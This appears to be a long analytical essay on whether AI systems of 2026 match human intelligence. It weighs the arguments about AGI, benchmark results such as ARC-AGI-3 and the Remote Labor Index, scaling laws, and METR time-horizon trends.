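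Training on tasks closer to creative work also has mixed effects. *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards* (2026) trained models of three sizes on word-association puzzles and compared them with the originals on 23 measures of creativity. All three improved on 8 measures, including some of story writing and understanding humour. If each result had been a coin toss, all three would have improved on about three measures. Some of the training therefore probably carried over, but on the other 15 measures at least one model failed to improve, and the smallest model's vocabulary shrank on one task.

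Even within reasoning, training that raises scores on other tests may not carry over to harder problems of the kind practised. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) trained a model on artificial logic problems and then tested it on ordinary benchmarks. Training on simple "if … then" problems raised the average score from 49.4 to about 52 per cent, and training on richer logic, with words like "all" and "some", raised it to 60.1. But on logic problems about three times as deep as the hardest in training, the trained models did no better than chance.

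Transfer between tasks also depends on which one the model is trained on. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) calculated statistical guarantees of performance for models trained in one of four domains and tested in another. The guarantee improved in nine of the twelve combinations. Mathematics was the best domain to train in, but training in the others did little for mathematics or made results there slightly worse. Writing database queries was the most isolated skill. How much success at one task helps with others therefore varies, even among tasks that a computer can check.

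### Where progress can stall

Reward models extend training to tasks without a checkable answer, but only as far as people can judge the results. Roitblat gives the example of protecting Venice from the sea. People could raise the city, build flood barriers or concentrate on reducing carbon emissions, and even after they choose, nobody can say definitively whether they chose the best solution. Deciding whether to move an elderly parent into a home is a smaller problem of the same kind. A reward model can learn which advice people like, but that advice may not turn out well.

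Scarce data is a related obstacle. Next-word prediction spread to so many tasks because people had already written an enormous amount for other reasons. Nobody had recorded what experienced nurses notice on entering a room, or what a potter feels in the clay. Developers can collect such data, but each collection may help with only one skill, in which case every task would need new work, as with AlphaZero.

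Learning during use may not improve at all, even as other abilities do. In-context learning lets a model pick up a new task within a conversation, but the model loses what it learned when the conversation ends unless the software around it saves notes. This is why the score for memory storage stayed at zero between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and more of the same training would not have changed it.

Teaching machines physical skills involves the same difficulty with data, as well as others. Mitchell quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who thought conscious reasoning was a thin veneer over a billion years of evolved experience in perceiving and moving. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, otherwise very optimistic, admitted in 2023 that manual labour was still a major challenge for the most sophisticated AI. A robot can practise in a simulation, but this helps only if simulated objects behave like real ones, so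 that a cup, for example, slips as it would in a real hand.

Some abilities seem to stall only because of how they are scored. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig describe research on arithmetic with five-digit numbers, where small models got every answer wrong and larger models suddenly got most of them right. With partial credit for correct digits, the improvement was gradual. A model that gets each of five digits right half the time, independently, gets the whole answer right only 3 per cent of the time (0.5^5). At 90 per cent per digit, it gets the whole answer right 59 per cent of the time. A score near zero can therefore hide steady progress, so it is worth looking for partial success before concluding that an ability has stopped improving.

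### The AI effect and the opposite mistake

People often stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. This is called the AI effect. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* gives the example of chess, which was a proxy for thinking until Deep Blue won, after which it seemed much less important. Hofstadter argues that people downgrade such tasks to mere mechanical abilities to preserve what is special about humanity.

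Some experimental evidence supports a motive like this. Stanford's business school describes a study by Monin and Santoro in which about 800 people read an article about either AI or trees. Those who read about AI then rated traits such as personality and morality as more essential to being human. The study was about ideas of human nature, not definitions of intelligence, so it supports Hofstadter only indirectly.

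The AI effect is sometimes justified. People used to treat chess both as one human ability among many and as an indicator of all the others. Deep Blue showed that it was a poor indicator, because a machine could play superbly without being able to do anything else. People were right to stop treating a win at chess as a sign of general intelligence. But chess still belongs on the list of human abilities, and a machine that plays it has that ability, whatever method it uses.

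People can also lower the standard. In *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, Marcus accused Agüera y Arcas and Norvig of an "epic act of goal-post shifting" for announcing in 2023 that AGI had arrived. Both sides can make this accusation as long as nobody has fixed the range and the reference group.

The opposite error is to treat each solved task as a fixed share of the whole. Roitblat criticises an estimate from early 2025 that machines had achieved 88 per cent of the capabilities needed for AGI. Even if someone had a complete list of capabilities, readers could wrongly infer from such a figure that only 12 per cent of the work remained. If there were 100 capabilities and each took 10 per cent more effort than the one before, developers would have done less than a third of the work after the first 88. The percentage could also understate progress, if a single new method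 then solved the remaining twelve together.

### When the inference is sound

Success at some tasks is evidence about the others only if it would be less likely in a world where the others are out of reach. Let S be the observed successes and R the hypothesis that the same method will reach the remaining abilities. By Bayes' theorem,

odds of R after S = odds of R before S × P(S given R) / P(S given not R)

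Deep Blue's victory was about equally likely whether or not tree search could lead to conversation, so the likelihood ratio was close to 1 and the victory was almost no evidence about conversation. Success at tasks that nobody trained a system for is stronger evidence for R, because a method that works only on its training tasks would rarely produce it. If such a success is four times as likely when R is true as when it is false, someone who gave R a 50 per cent chance should raise that to 80 per cent.

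For the ratio to be well above 1, and for R to be about total AI, four conditions should hold:

1. Someone has stated the range beforehand.
2. One system has the abilities, or developers can combine them in one system without losing any.
3. The remaining abilities have what the method needs, such as examples, a reliable reward or opportunities to practise.
4. The gains extend to tasks that developers didn't train for, including the kinds at which the system is weakest.

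Language models come much closer to meeting these conditions than any earlier system did. Their record is good evidence that further training will help with a new kind of written problem whose answers can be checked. It is weaker evidence for fiction or advice, where training on checkable tasks has brought smaller or uncertain gains. It is hardly evidence for an ability that has stayed at zero while related abilities improved, unless developers change the method to address that ability.

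## Do the systems of 2026 already match human intelligence?

If machines already match human intelligence, nobody needs to infer from their progress that they will. In 2026, several researchers and company executives announced that machines had reached this level. Four academics made the most careful version of the claim in February, seven months before the most famous version.

### The case that they do

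*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), a comment in *Nature*, argues that current language models are AGI by reasonable standards. It starts from a common informal definition, that a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes the comment as saying that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but that we can recognise clear cases without one, such as people, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which don't.

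In an article, Erika Johnson of the University of California San Diego argues that a system can have general intelligence without being perfect, mastering every subject, working like a human brain or surpassing people. No individual person is perfect or knows everything, so Johnson considers it unfair to demand this of a machine.

The argument itself is an inference to the best explanation. We judge other people to be intelligent because nothing else explains so well what they say and which problems they solve. Chen and colleagues apply the same reasoning to machines, with three tiers of increasingly demanding evidence:

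1. At the Turing-test level, a system can read, write and hold an adequate conversation.
2. At the expert level, it wins gold medals at olympiads, solves PhD-level problems in several fields, and reasons competently about creative and practical matters.
3. At the superhuman level, it makes revolutionary scientific discoveries.

Chen and colleagues think leading models have already reached the first two tiers. In a March 2025 study by other researchers at the same university, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they picked the actual humans. Chen and colleagues don't require the third tier because few people would reach it. They add that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than we already have for models.

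Much of the comment answers objections:

- **Models have no goals of their own.** Neither did the Oracle of Delphi, if we imagine it as a system that answers accurately but only when asked, and it would still be intelligent.
- **They have no bodies.** People would call an alien intelligent if it communicated only by radio. The physicist Stephen Hawking interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech.
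- **They have no model of the world.** Having one only requires the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different.
- **They make things up.** People also have false memories and often assert them confidently.
- **They need far more data than children do.** A chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year.

Even if all these answers work, the conclusion is weaker than the comment's title suggests. The phrase "almost all" cognitive tasks allows exceptions, and Chen and colleagues explicitly say universal mastery isn't required, so they are arguing for a very broad partial AI.

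### Are people and models comparable?

Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, objects that the comment treats people and language models as black boxes to be judged by their outputs. Nobody fully understands how human minds work, so we have no explanation for people's intelligent behaviour other than intelligence. But engineers built language models and know that they work by statistically predicting the next piece of text. Vannacci thinks this explains what the models do without reference to intelligence, so establishing AGI would require finding behaviour that the known mechanism could not fully explain.

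No machine that works as its builders intended could meet this standard, and people might fail it too if neuroscientists fully explained how the brain works. Explaining how something is done doesn't show that it isn't being done. For example, a calculator adds even though engineers know exactly how it works. Someone can also know that training rewards good predictions without knowing what a network learned in order to make them. Leon Bergen, one of the four, told Johnson that developers built very capable systems without understanding why they succeeded.

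The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes a better objection in the comments at Daily Nous. An inference to the best explanation should use all the available evidence, including what produced the behaviour. A shopper can tell at a glance that an apple is real, but should look harder after learning that a factory nearby makes convincing wax ones. Similarly, when a person answers well, we know that a normal human brain produced the answer, whereas we know that a language model's answer was produced quite differently.

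This matters most when we generalise from tested tasks to untested ones. A person's success on a test such as the bar exam is good evidence of many other abilities, but a model's success may not be. So Maudlin is right that the same test results support a weaker conclusion about machines, though his point doesn't count against the abilities a model has demonstrated.

Maudlin also thinks that behaviour can't establish intelligence, because a large enough look-up table, with a stored reply for every possible question, would behave just as well with no intelligence. The table would need far more entries than the visible universe has atoms (roughly 10^80), since 50-word questions drawn from a vocabulary of only 1,000 words already allow 10^150 combinations. Maudlin accepts this but considers it irrelevant, and says that language models now prove that an unintelligent system can give good answers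 without being so large. But this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which the argument was supposed to show.

Other commenters criticized individual answers. Will Conner suggested that general intelligence requires a system to form new goals in new situations and pursue them adaptively. He also thought the remark about the Oracle of Delphi was far too quick. Daniel Story pointed out that the comment defines general intelligence by what people can do, but then calls it biased to expect physical abilities. Limiting the definition to cognitive tasks would remove the inconsistency, but the conclusion would then apply only to those tasks.

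The answer about chess masters is the weakest, because the ability to learn is itself a human ability and matters a great deal to someone starting a new job. This is true even though learning speed makes no difference to how well someone plays chess once they have learned.

A commenter at the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2026) pointed to research for and against the idea that language models have models of the world. *Turing cycles* (2026) replies to the comment as a whole that human-level intelligence is a tangle of related abilities, so the answer to its title question is yes in one sense and no in another. This seems right, so the useful question is which abilities are still missing.

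### The announcements of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Earlier in the year, the company's president, Greg Brockman, had estimated that he was "70 to 80% there", according to R&D World. At the launch he told reporters that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", Information Age reports. AGI Society quotes him as saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

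In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman said more vaguely that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold for AGI, which seems hard to refute with any evidence.

Brockman's reason for thinking that Astra was more general than earlier models was that it could use computers. Until recently, a model could use a piece of software only if somebody had written a connector for it, and many programs had none. A model that reads the screen and operates the keyboard and mouse can attempt anything that a person does with a computer. This is a good argument that one system can now attempt a much wider range of tasks, but it does not establish how many of them the system completes.

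Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang announced that AGI had arrived, but he did not define it. When he made a similar claim in March, he conceded that the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia were zero. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. Gary Marcus called Huang's post "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat", as quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*.

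OpenAI itself was more restrained. The Next Web found that the company's official launch posts listed benchmark results and did not use the term AGI. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term". On the same day as Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay calling for extreme caution because no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

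Toby Walsh doubted that Astra had matched all human cognitive abilities. He told Information Age that he would eat his hat if people didn't find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Looking for such things is a sensible way to test a total claim. Forrester criticizes Marcus's ten tasks because several seem to require superintelligence, and tasks that an eight-year-old can do avoid that fault. Some of the mistakes in *Humanity's First Exam*, such as miscounting coffee mugs, are close to what Walsh had in mind.

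Ben Goertzel, who had been using Astra, told Musser that it only did things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacked a creative spark.

AGI Society compared Astra's published results with tests that researchers had proposed over the years. It found no generally accepted test for AGI, and no Astra results for several of the proposed tests. For Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, in which a machine must create something that its designers can't explain, the only evidence came from earlier GPT models. The available results varied widely. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench. The comparison leaves Brockman's and Huang's claims unproven, but it doesn't refute them, because neither man said what would count.

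### Why Astra had two scores on ARC-AGI-3

Brockman relied heavily on ARC-AGI-3, the latest benchmark based on Chollet's definition of intelligence. ARC Prize, which runs it, defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill that a person can, as efficiently as a person can. ARC-AGI-3 tests a small part of this with simple turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules, decide what the goal might be and plan how to reach it.

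The ARC-AGI-3 score depends on efficiency as well as success, since it compares the number of actions a model takes with a human baseline. ARC Prize says that people can solve every game, but a typical person uses too many actions to get full marks. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent.

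Soon after the benchmark appeared in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1 per cent. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes how they failed. In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 learned that one action turned a bucket and another poured paint, but never inferred that it had to line up the bucket before pouring. Other runs failed because the model mistook the game for a familiar one, such as Tetris or Breakout, and tried to play that instead.

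The harness caused some of the trouble. When OpenAI examined GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts, it found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the plans behind them. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

OpenAI then changed two settings. One kept the reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarised old material instead of deleting it as the official harness did. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it wrote a sixth as much text.

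ARC Prize now uses two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the model's own notes, while the Provider Adapter keeps the reasoning and compacts long conversations. The table gives scores for both, taken from ARC Prize and from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.8% | |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
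| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the fair comparison between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol is 62.7 per cent with 7.8, because the 99.9 per cent that many people compared with Sol's score came from a different harness. That is still an enormous improvement in two months.

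But the higher score seems fairer for a comparison with people, because the human testers could remember what they were thinking from one move to the next. Chollet accepts general-purpose settings available to every customer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He rules out harnesses that developers design for the benchmark or that contain knowledge of its format.

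The lower score still reflects a weakness in the model. In the Standard harness, Astra could write down anything it expected to need, but it evidently didn't write down enough. Its scores there also rose with more thinking, from 38.6 per cent at medium effort to 62.7 at the maximum. With the Provider Adapter, it scored between 98.4 and 99.9 at every setting from medium upwards. So Astra could work out the games quite easily but was much worse at leaving itself useful notes, which is a handicap on any job too long for it to keep in view at once.

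ARC Prize reports that, with its reasoning intact, Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels. It turned unfamiliar games into compact logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of them. This also weakens Conner's objection about goals, because nobody told the model what the goal of a game was, although someone did have to start the game and ask it to play.

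It is less clear how far this ability extends beyond such games. Developers had known the format since March and could train models on similar puzzles. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a test of this possibility with Witness, a private set of puzzle games. Opus 5 had quadrupled the record on ARC-AGI-3, but improved much less on Witness. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before its first move, but did worse than its predecessor in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. The maker of Witness thinks this pattern fits training on one genre of puzzle, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used. The same doubt applies to Astra's score, but with less force because nobody has reported a similar test of it.

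A system can also do well at these games but at little else. ARC Prize runs a separate competition, and its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes the entries as purpose-built for ARC Prize's benchmarks. The winner on ARC-AGI-3, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56 per cent, more than GPT-6 Astra scored in the Standard harness, though they may not have played the same games. Nobody would call the Tufa Labs entry AGI. ARC Prize said it wasn't claiming that Astra was AGI either, and it is already preparing ARC-AGI-4, which will test whether systems can come up with new ideas.

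### From the Riemann hypothesis to freelance work

In mathematics, the best systems can do things that a typical adult, or even a typical mathematician, could not. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where a certain function equals zero, which determines how regularly the prime numbers are spread. AI systems have also proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. This result implies that the permanent is vastly harder to compute than the determinant, although their formulas differ only in some plus and minus signs. With these results and OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, machines have arguably reached Chen and colleagues' third tier, at least in mathematics.

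They do much less well at ordinary office work. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* tests agents on 122 long professional tasks from 55 sub-industries. The best system, Gemini 4 Carbon, passed 45.9 per cent, and GPT-6 Astra passed 42.6. (OpenAI had reported 59.3 per cent for Astra on Agents' Last Exam, possibly on a different version.) Gemini's average score was much higher, at 77.4 per cent, so agents often complete most of a task but get some part wrong. Employers may find such work useful, but somebody still has to check it for mistakes.

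The Remote Labor Index is closer to real employment. Ren, Hausenloy and colleagues (2025) built it from projects that people had paid freelancers to do. The Decoder reports that it contains 240 projects, worth $144,000 in total. Human evaluators compare the machine's work on each project with that of a paid professional, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the machine's work to be at least as good.

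When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent had a rate of 2.5 per cent, or 6 projects out of 240. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports rates for three models from 2026, with GPT-5.5 at 6.3 per cent, Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3 per cent and Claude Fable 5 at 15.8 per cent, or about 38 projects. These figures date from the middle of the year, and models released since then would probably do better. Despite this rapid improvement, the best system still fell short of the professional on about 200 of the 240 projects.

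The index shows that machines don't yet match professionals at professional work. Most adults would also fail at a freelancer's project from a trade they had never learned, so this doesn't mean that Fable 5 was less capable than a typical adult.

Even a perfect score would not show that machines could replace the freelancers. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) examined this index and two similar benchmarks and found their tasks well defined and fairly self-contained. Much of a real job is finding out what the client wants, or noticing that the request has changed.

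OpenAI reported no result for Astra on GDPval, the company's own test of professional tasks (EconoTimes, 2026). That result would have been the most obvious evidence of whether the model meets the definition in OpenAI's Charter, which concerns economically valuable work.

The economist Basil Halperin looks for evidence in interest rates. He told Roytburg that each extra percentage point of economic growth should add roughly a point to real rates (interest rates after inflation). If investors expected machines to take over most work soon and growth to reach 10 per cent, real rates should be near 10 per cent. Real rates have risen by three or four points since 2021, but Halperin attributes only some of that rise to spending on AI, and the release of Astra hardly moved them. This evidence shows only what investors expect, and they may be wrong.

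### Learning on the job

GPT-5 scored zero for storing new memories, but developers have since found ways to work around the problem. OpenAI says that when a job in Codex, its coding agent, grows too long for Astra to read all at once, the model can keep notes and search the earlier record for anything it left out of them. Earlier models had to summarize their work so far, and each summary could lose details such as why a repair had failed. The paper that won first place in ARC Prize's 2026 competition takes a similar approach, according to Faisal. A model receives the complete history of what it saw and did, and can search it with code.

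For many purposes, notes are as good as memory. An assistant that has noted that a client dislikes phone calls doesn't need to learn it any other way. But people also acquire skills that they can't write down, and a model that relies on notes can't gain them that way. Someone who spends a summer with a birdwatcher may learn to tell two similar calls apart, but no written note would let a beginner do the same.

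Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI's staff had spent much of the year painstakingly writing instructions to show their models how the company does things. A new employee would pick up a lot of this by working there. Astra worked better without many of the instructions because it found better methods by itself. That is impressive, but it comes from better training and does not mean that Astra had learned the company's habits.

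ARC-AGI-3 shows that models can learn quickly within a single game, but they don't turn that experience into a lasting skill, as people do. David Duffy, another commenter at Daily Nous, compared language models to people with Korsakoff's syndrome, a brain disorder that severely damages memory. He thought someone with the syndrome could still be generally intelligent. That seems right, so the lack of lasting learning doesn't refute Chen and colleagues' conclusion. But neither such a person nor a language model matches a typical adult at learning.

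### One system or several?

AI systems can now prove the Riemann hypothesis, master unfamiliar games and complete some freelance projects, but no single system has done all three. The table shows which system produced each result.

| Task | Result | System |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | Proved | Claude, working with a mathematician |
| Navier–Stokes equations | Proved | An unreleased OpenAI model |
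| Unfamiliar games, Standard harness | 81.2% | Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Computer use (OSWorld 2.0) | 72.6% | GPT-6 Astra |
| Long professional tasks | 45.9% | Gemini 4 Carbon |
| Freelance projects | 15.8% | Claude Fable 5 |

Such a list shows at most that some machine can do each task, which is not enough for total AI. The systems also ran in different harnesses, as Gemini 4 Carbon and Astra did in Snorkel AI's test.

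The distinction matters less for the models on sale than it did in the days of chess programs, because the leading models have very similar abilities. On Snorkel AI's test, the top six all passed between 41 and 46 per cent of the tasks, and on ARC-AGI-3 three companies' models scored above 97 per cent with their reasoning preserved. A single model could probably come close to the best published result on most of these tests. The gap is wider for the mathematical proofs, where one came from a model that nobody outside OpenAI can use and another from a collaboration with an expert.

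In office work, the evidence doesn't support even the weaker claim. If the best available system matches a professional on only 38 of 240 projects, there are probably many that no existing machine can do to that standard.

### The answer for each range

The systems of late 2026 are very broad but still partial AI when compared with a typical adult on cognitive tasks. They surpass that adult in mathematics, general knowledge and learning the rules of a new puzzle. But they are worse at acquiring lasting skills from experience, and they still make elementary mistakes about what they see. Chen and colleagues can reasonably call these systems AGI if matching people on "almost all" cognitive tasks is enough and learning on the job is an allowed exception. The systems fall short much more clearly when compared with experts in every profession.

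The bodily range includes the cognitive one, so these systems can't be total over the bodily range either. Even without that argument, a lot would be missing. AGI Society lists several tests, including the Coffee Test, usually credited to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a robot has to enter an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. The results it gives for Astra cover reasoning, browsing, programming, science and other work at a computer, and none of them is evidence that Astra could pass the Coffee Test.

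Machines also can't yet do most paid work, let alone all of it. They fall short even on the freelance projects, which people can do entirely at a computer. Measured results have changed fastest for this kind of work, with the best automation rate rising about sixfold in less than a year, so the answer for it could soon be out of date. Jobs such as nursing and plumbing would still require a capable robot.

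None of these scores can settle whether the systems match people in inner features such as understanding and consciousness. Vannacci and Maudlin have a stronger case here than they do about abilities. If "intelligence" means a particular kind of inner process, it is reasonable to ask how a system produces its answers as well as how good they are. Nobody yet knows enough about how either brains or language models work to say whether the two are alike in the ways that matter.

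## How far can present trends be extended?

The systems of late 2026 are partial AI, so anyone who expects total AI has to explain what further progress will add and when. Forecasters mostly do this by plotting some measure of progress against time or computing power, fitting a line and extending it.

### Scaling laws

Scaling laws are formulas for how much better a model predicts text as developers make it larger and train it on more data. They express the model's error as its loss. At each point in a text, the model gives a probability to the piece that comes next, and the loss is the average negative natural logarithm of these probabilities. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero, and a model that always gave the right piece a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69.

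Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published one of the best-known formulas in 2022, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of adjustable connections in the network, and D is the number of pieces of text in the training data. E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became, because no one can fully predict what people will write. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E at 1.69, A at 406.4, B at 410.7, α at 0.34 and β at 0.28.

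For a model with 70 billion connections and 1.4 trillion pieces of text, the formula gives a loss of 1.94. Making both ten times larger takes about a hundred times as much computing and lowers the loss to 1.81. Another hundredfold increase in computing lowers it to 1.75. Each step roughly halves the part of the loss above 1.69, so the model keeps improving, but each improvement is smaller than the last and takes far more computing.

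This kind of formula predicts loss very well. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI describes predicting the model's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. But the formula has no term for any particular ability, and rarely needed abilities hardly affect the loss.

In November 2026 OpenAI published its models' losses, which it called log-perplexity. They come from different test text, so they aren't comparable with the figures above. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that groundbreaking results in mathematics began with a model at about 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, commented that "not one soul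 upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where".

The same figures show that models can improve a lot with little change in loss. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had similar losses, so most of the improvement between them must have come from post-training, which the formula doesn't cover.

### METR's time horizon

The most influential trend in abilities comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, which expresses a system's ability as the length of task it can complete, measured by how long people need for the task rather than how long the machine runs.

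METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR hires skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks it averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI agent on each task six times and fits a curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where p(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes people time t, h is the length at which the chance is 50 per cent, and k determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is h. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the curve passes 80 per cent.

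A system with a two-hour horizon doesn't have an even chance at every two-hour task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Many of its failures were therefore on tasks it couldn't do, rather than occasional slips. The measured horizon is also longer than it would be if the tasks were timed on people already in the job, because METR's professionals come to each task without that background and so take longer.

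In January 2026, METR (2026) published new estimates based on 228 tasks, including these:

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |

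The horizon has doubled every 196 days on average since 2019, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024.

METR soon ran short of hard tasks. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November, using much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon is doubling roughly every 110 days.

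The growth rate is more reliable than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by no more than 10 per cent, although the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every human time were twice too long, every horizon would be too, and the rate of doubling would stay the same. But an error that grew with task length would change the rate, and METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its January set and estimated the times for the rest.

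Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI systems than tasks that take two minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models passed through the easier range in 2023 and 2024, which probably makes METR's recent trends look somewhat too fast. But growth has been quick beyond that range too. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon rose from 60 to 320 minutes in nine months, doubling about every 113 days.

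### From a working week to a working year

If the horizon is H₀ now and doubles every d days, then after t days it will be

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

One can test these trends on recent models. Claude Opus 4.5 came out 283 days before GPT-6 Astra. Starting from 5.3 hours for Opus 4.5, the 196-day trend predicts about 14 hours for Astra, the 131-day trend about 24, and the 89-day trend about 48. The reported figure of a working week, or roughly 40 hours, is closest to the fastest trend. This is only a loose check because METR changed the tasks in the meantime.

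Starting from 40 hours in September 2026, the horizon would have to grow fiftyfold, or double 5.6 times, to reach 2,000 hours, about a working year.

The projected date is later if the system has to succeed 80 per cent of the time. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's original time horizons for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 per cent and 25 minutes at 80 per cent. If that ratio of about 5.5 still holds, reaching a given time horizon at 80 per cent takes about 2.5 more doublings than at 50 per cent.

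The delay is longer still for real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data that OpenAI and Google have published about their own research to estimate that their AI systems reach 80 per cent success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. These times are 33 and 41 times shorter than an extrapolation of METR's measure would suggest. Closing a 33-fold gap would take another five doublings.

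| Doubling time | METR's tasks, 50% success | METR's tasks, 80% success | Real research tasks, 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2028 | August 2028 | November 2029 |
| 131 days | September 2028 | July 2029 | May 2031 |
| 196 days | September 2029 | January 2031 | September 2033 |

The dates differ by less than six years, even though the last column starts from a horizon about 180 times shorter than the first, because exponential growth quickly overcomes even a large fixed disadvantage. So the critics' strongest point is that the horizon may be growing more slowly on real work, as Naam argues it is at OpenAI, rather than that it is much shorter on such work.

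The evidence on that is mixed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents' success rose between March and October from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March. At those modest success rates, the length of task they could handle had therefore at least roughly doubled in seven months, about as fast as METR's 196-day trend. Naam's slower growth is for an 80 per cent success rate. Agents' ability to complete long tasks some of the time may be improving faster than their reliability on short ones.

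At 99% reliability, the curve through GPT-5's two figures would put its horizon even lower, at about half a minute. This is a guess, because METR doesn't report 99% horizons, which would require many more tasks. But a person who failed one half-minute task in a hundred would not seem unusually careless, so for some jobs the relevant horizon may be closer to half a minute than to two hours.

### Tasks that the trend leaves out

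None of the dates in the table is for total AI, even if we count only cognitive tasks. METR's tasks come from a few technical fields, and a computer can score most of them. Witkin adds in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks involve no other people and that mistakes seldom carry a penalty. He concludes that the benchmark indicates almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. That is too harsh, since the trend gave a fairly good forecast of Astra's results on similar tasks, but he is right that the trend can't support a claim about work in general.

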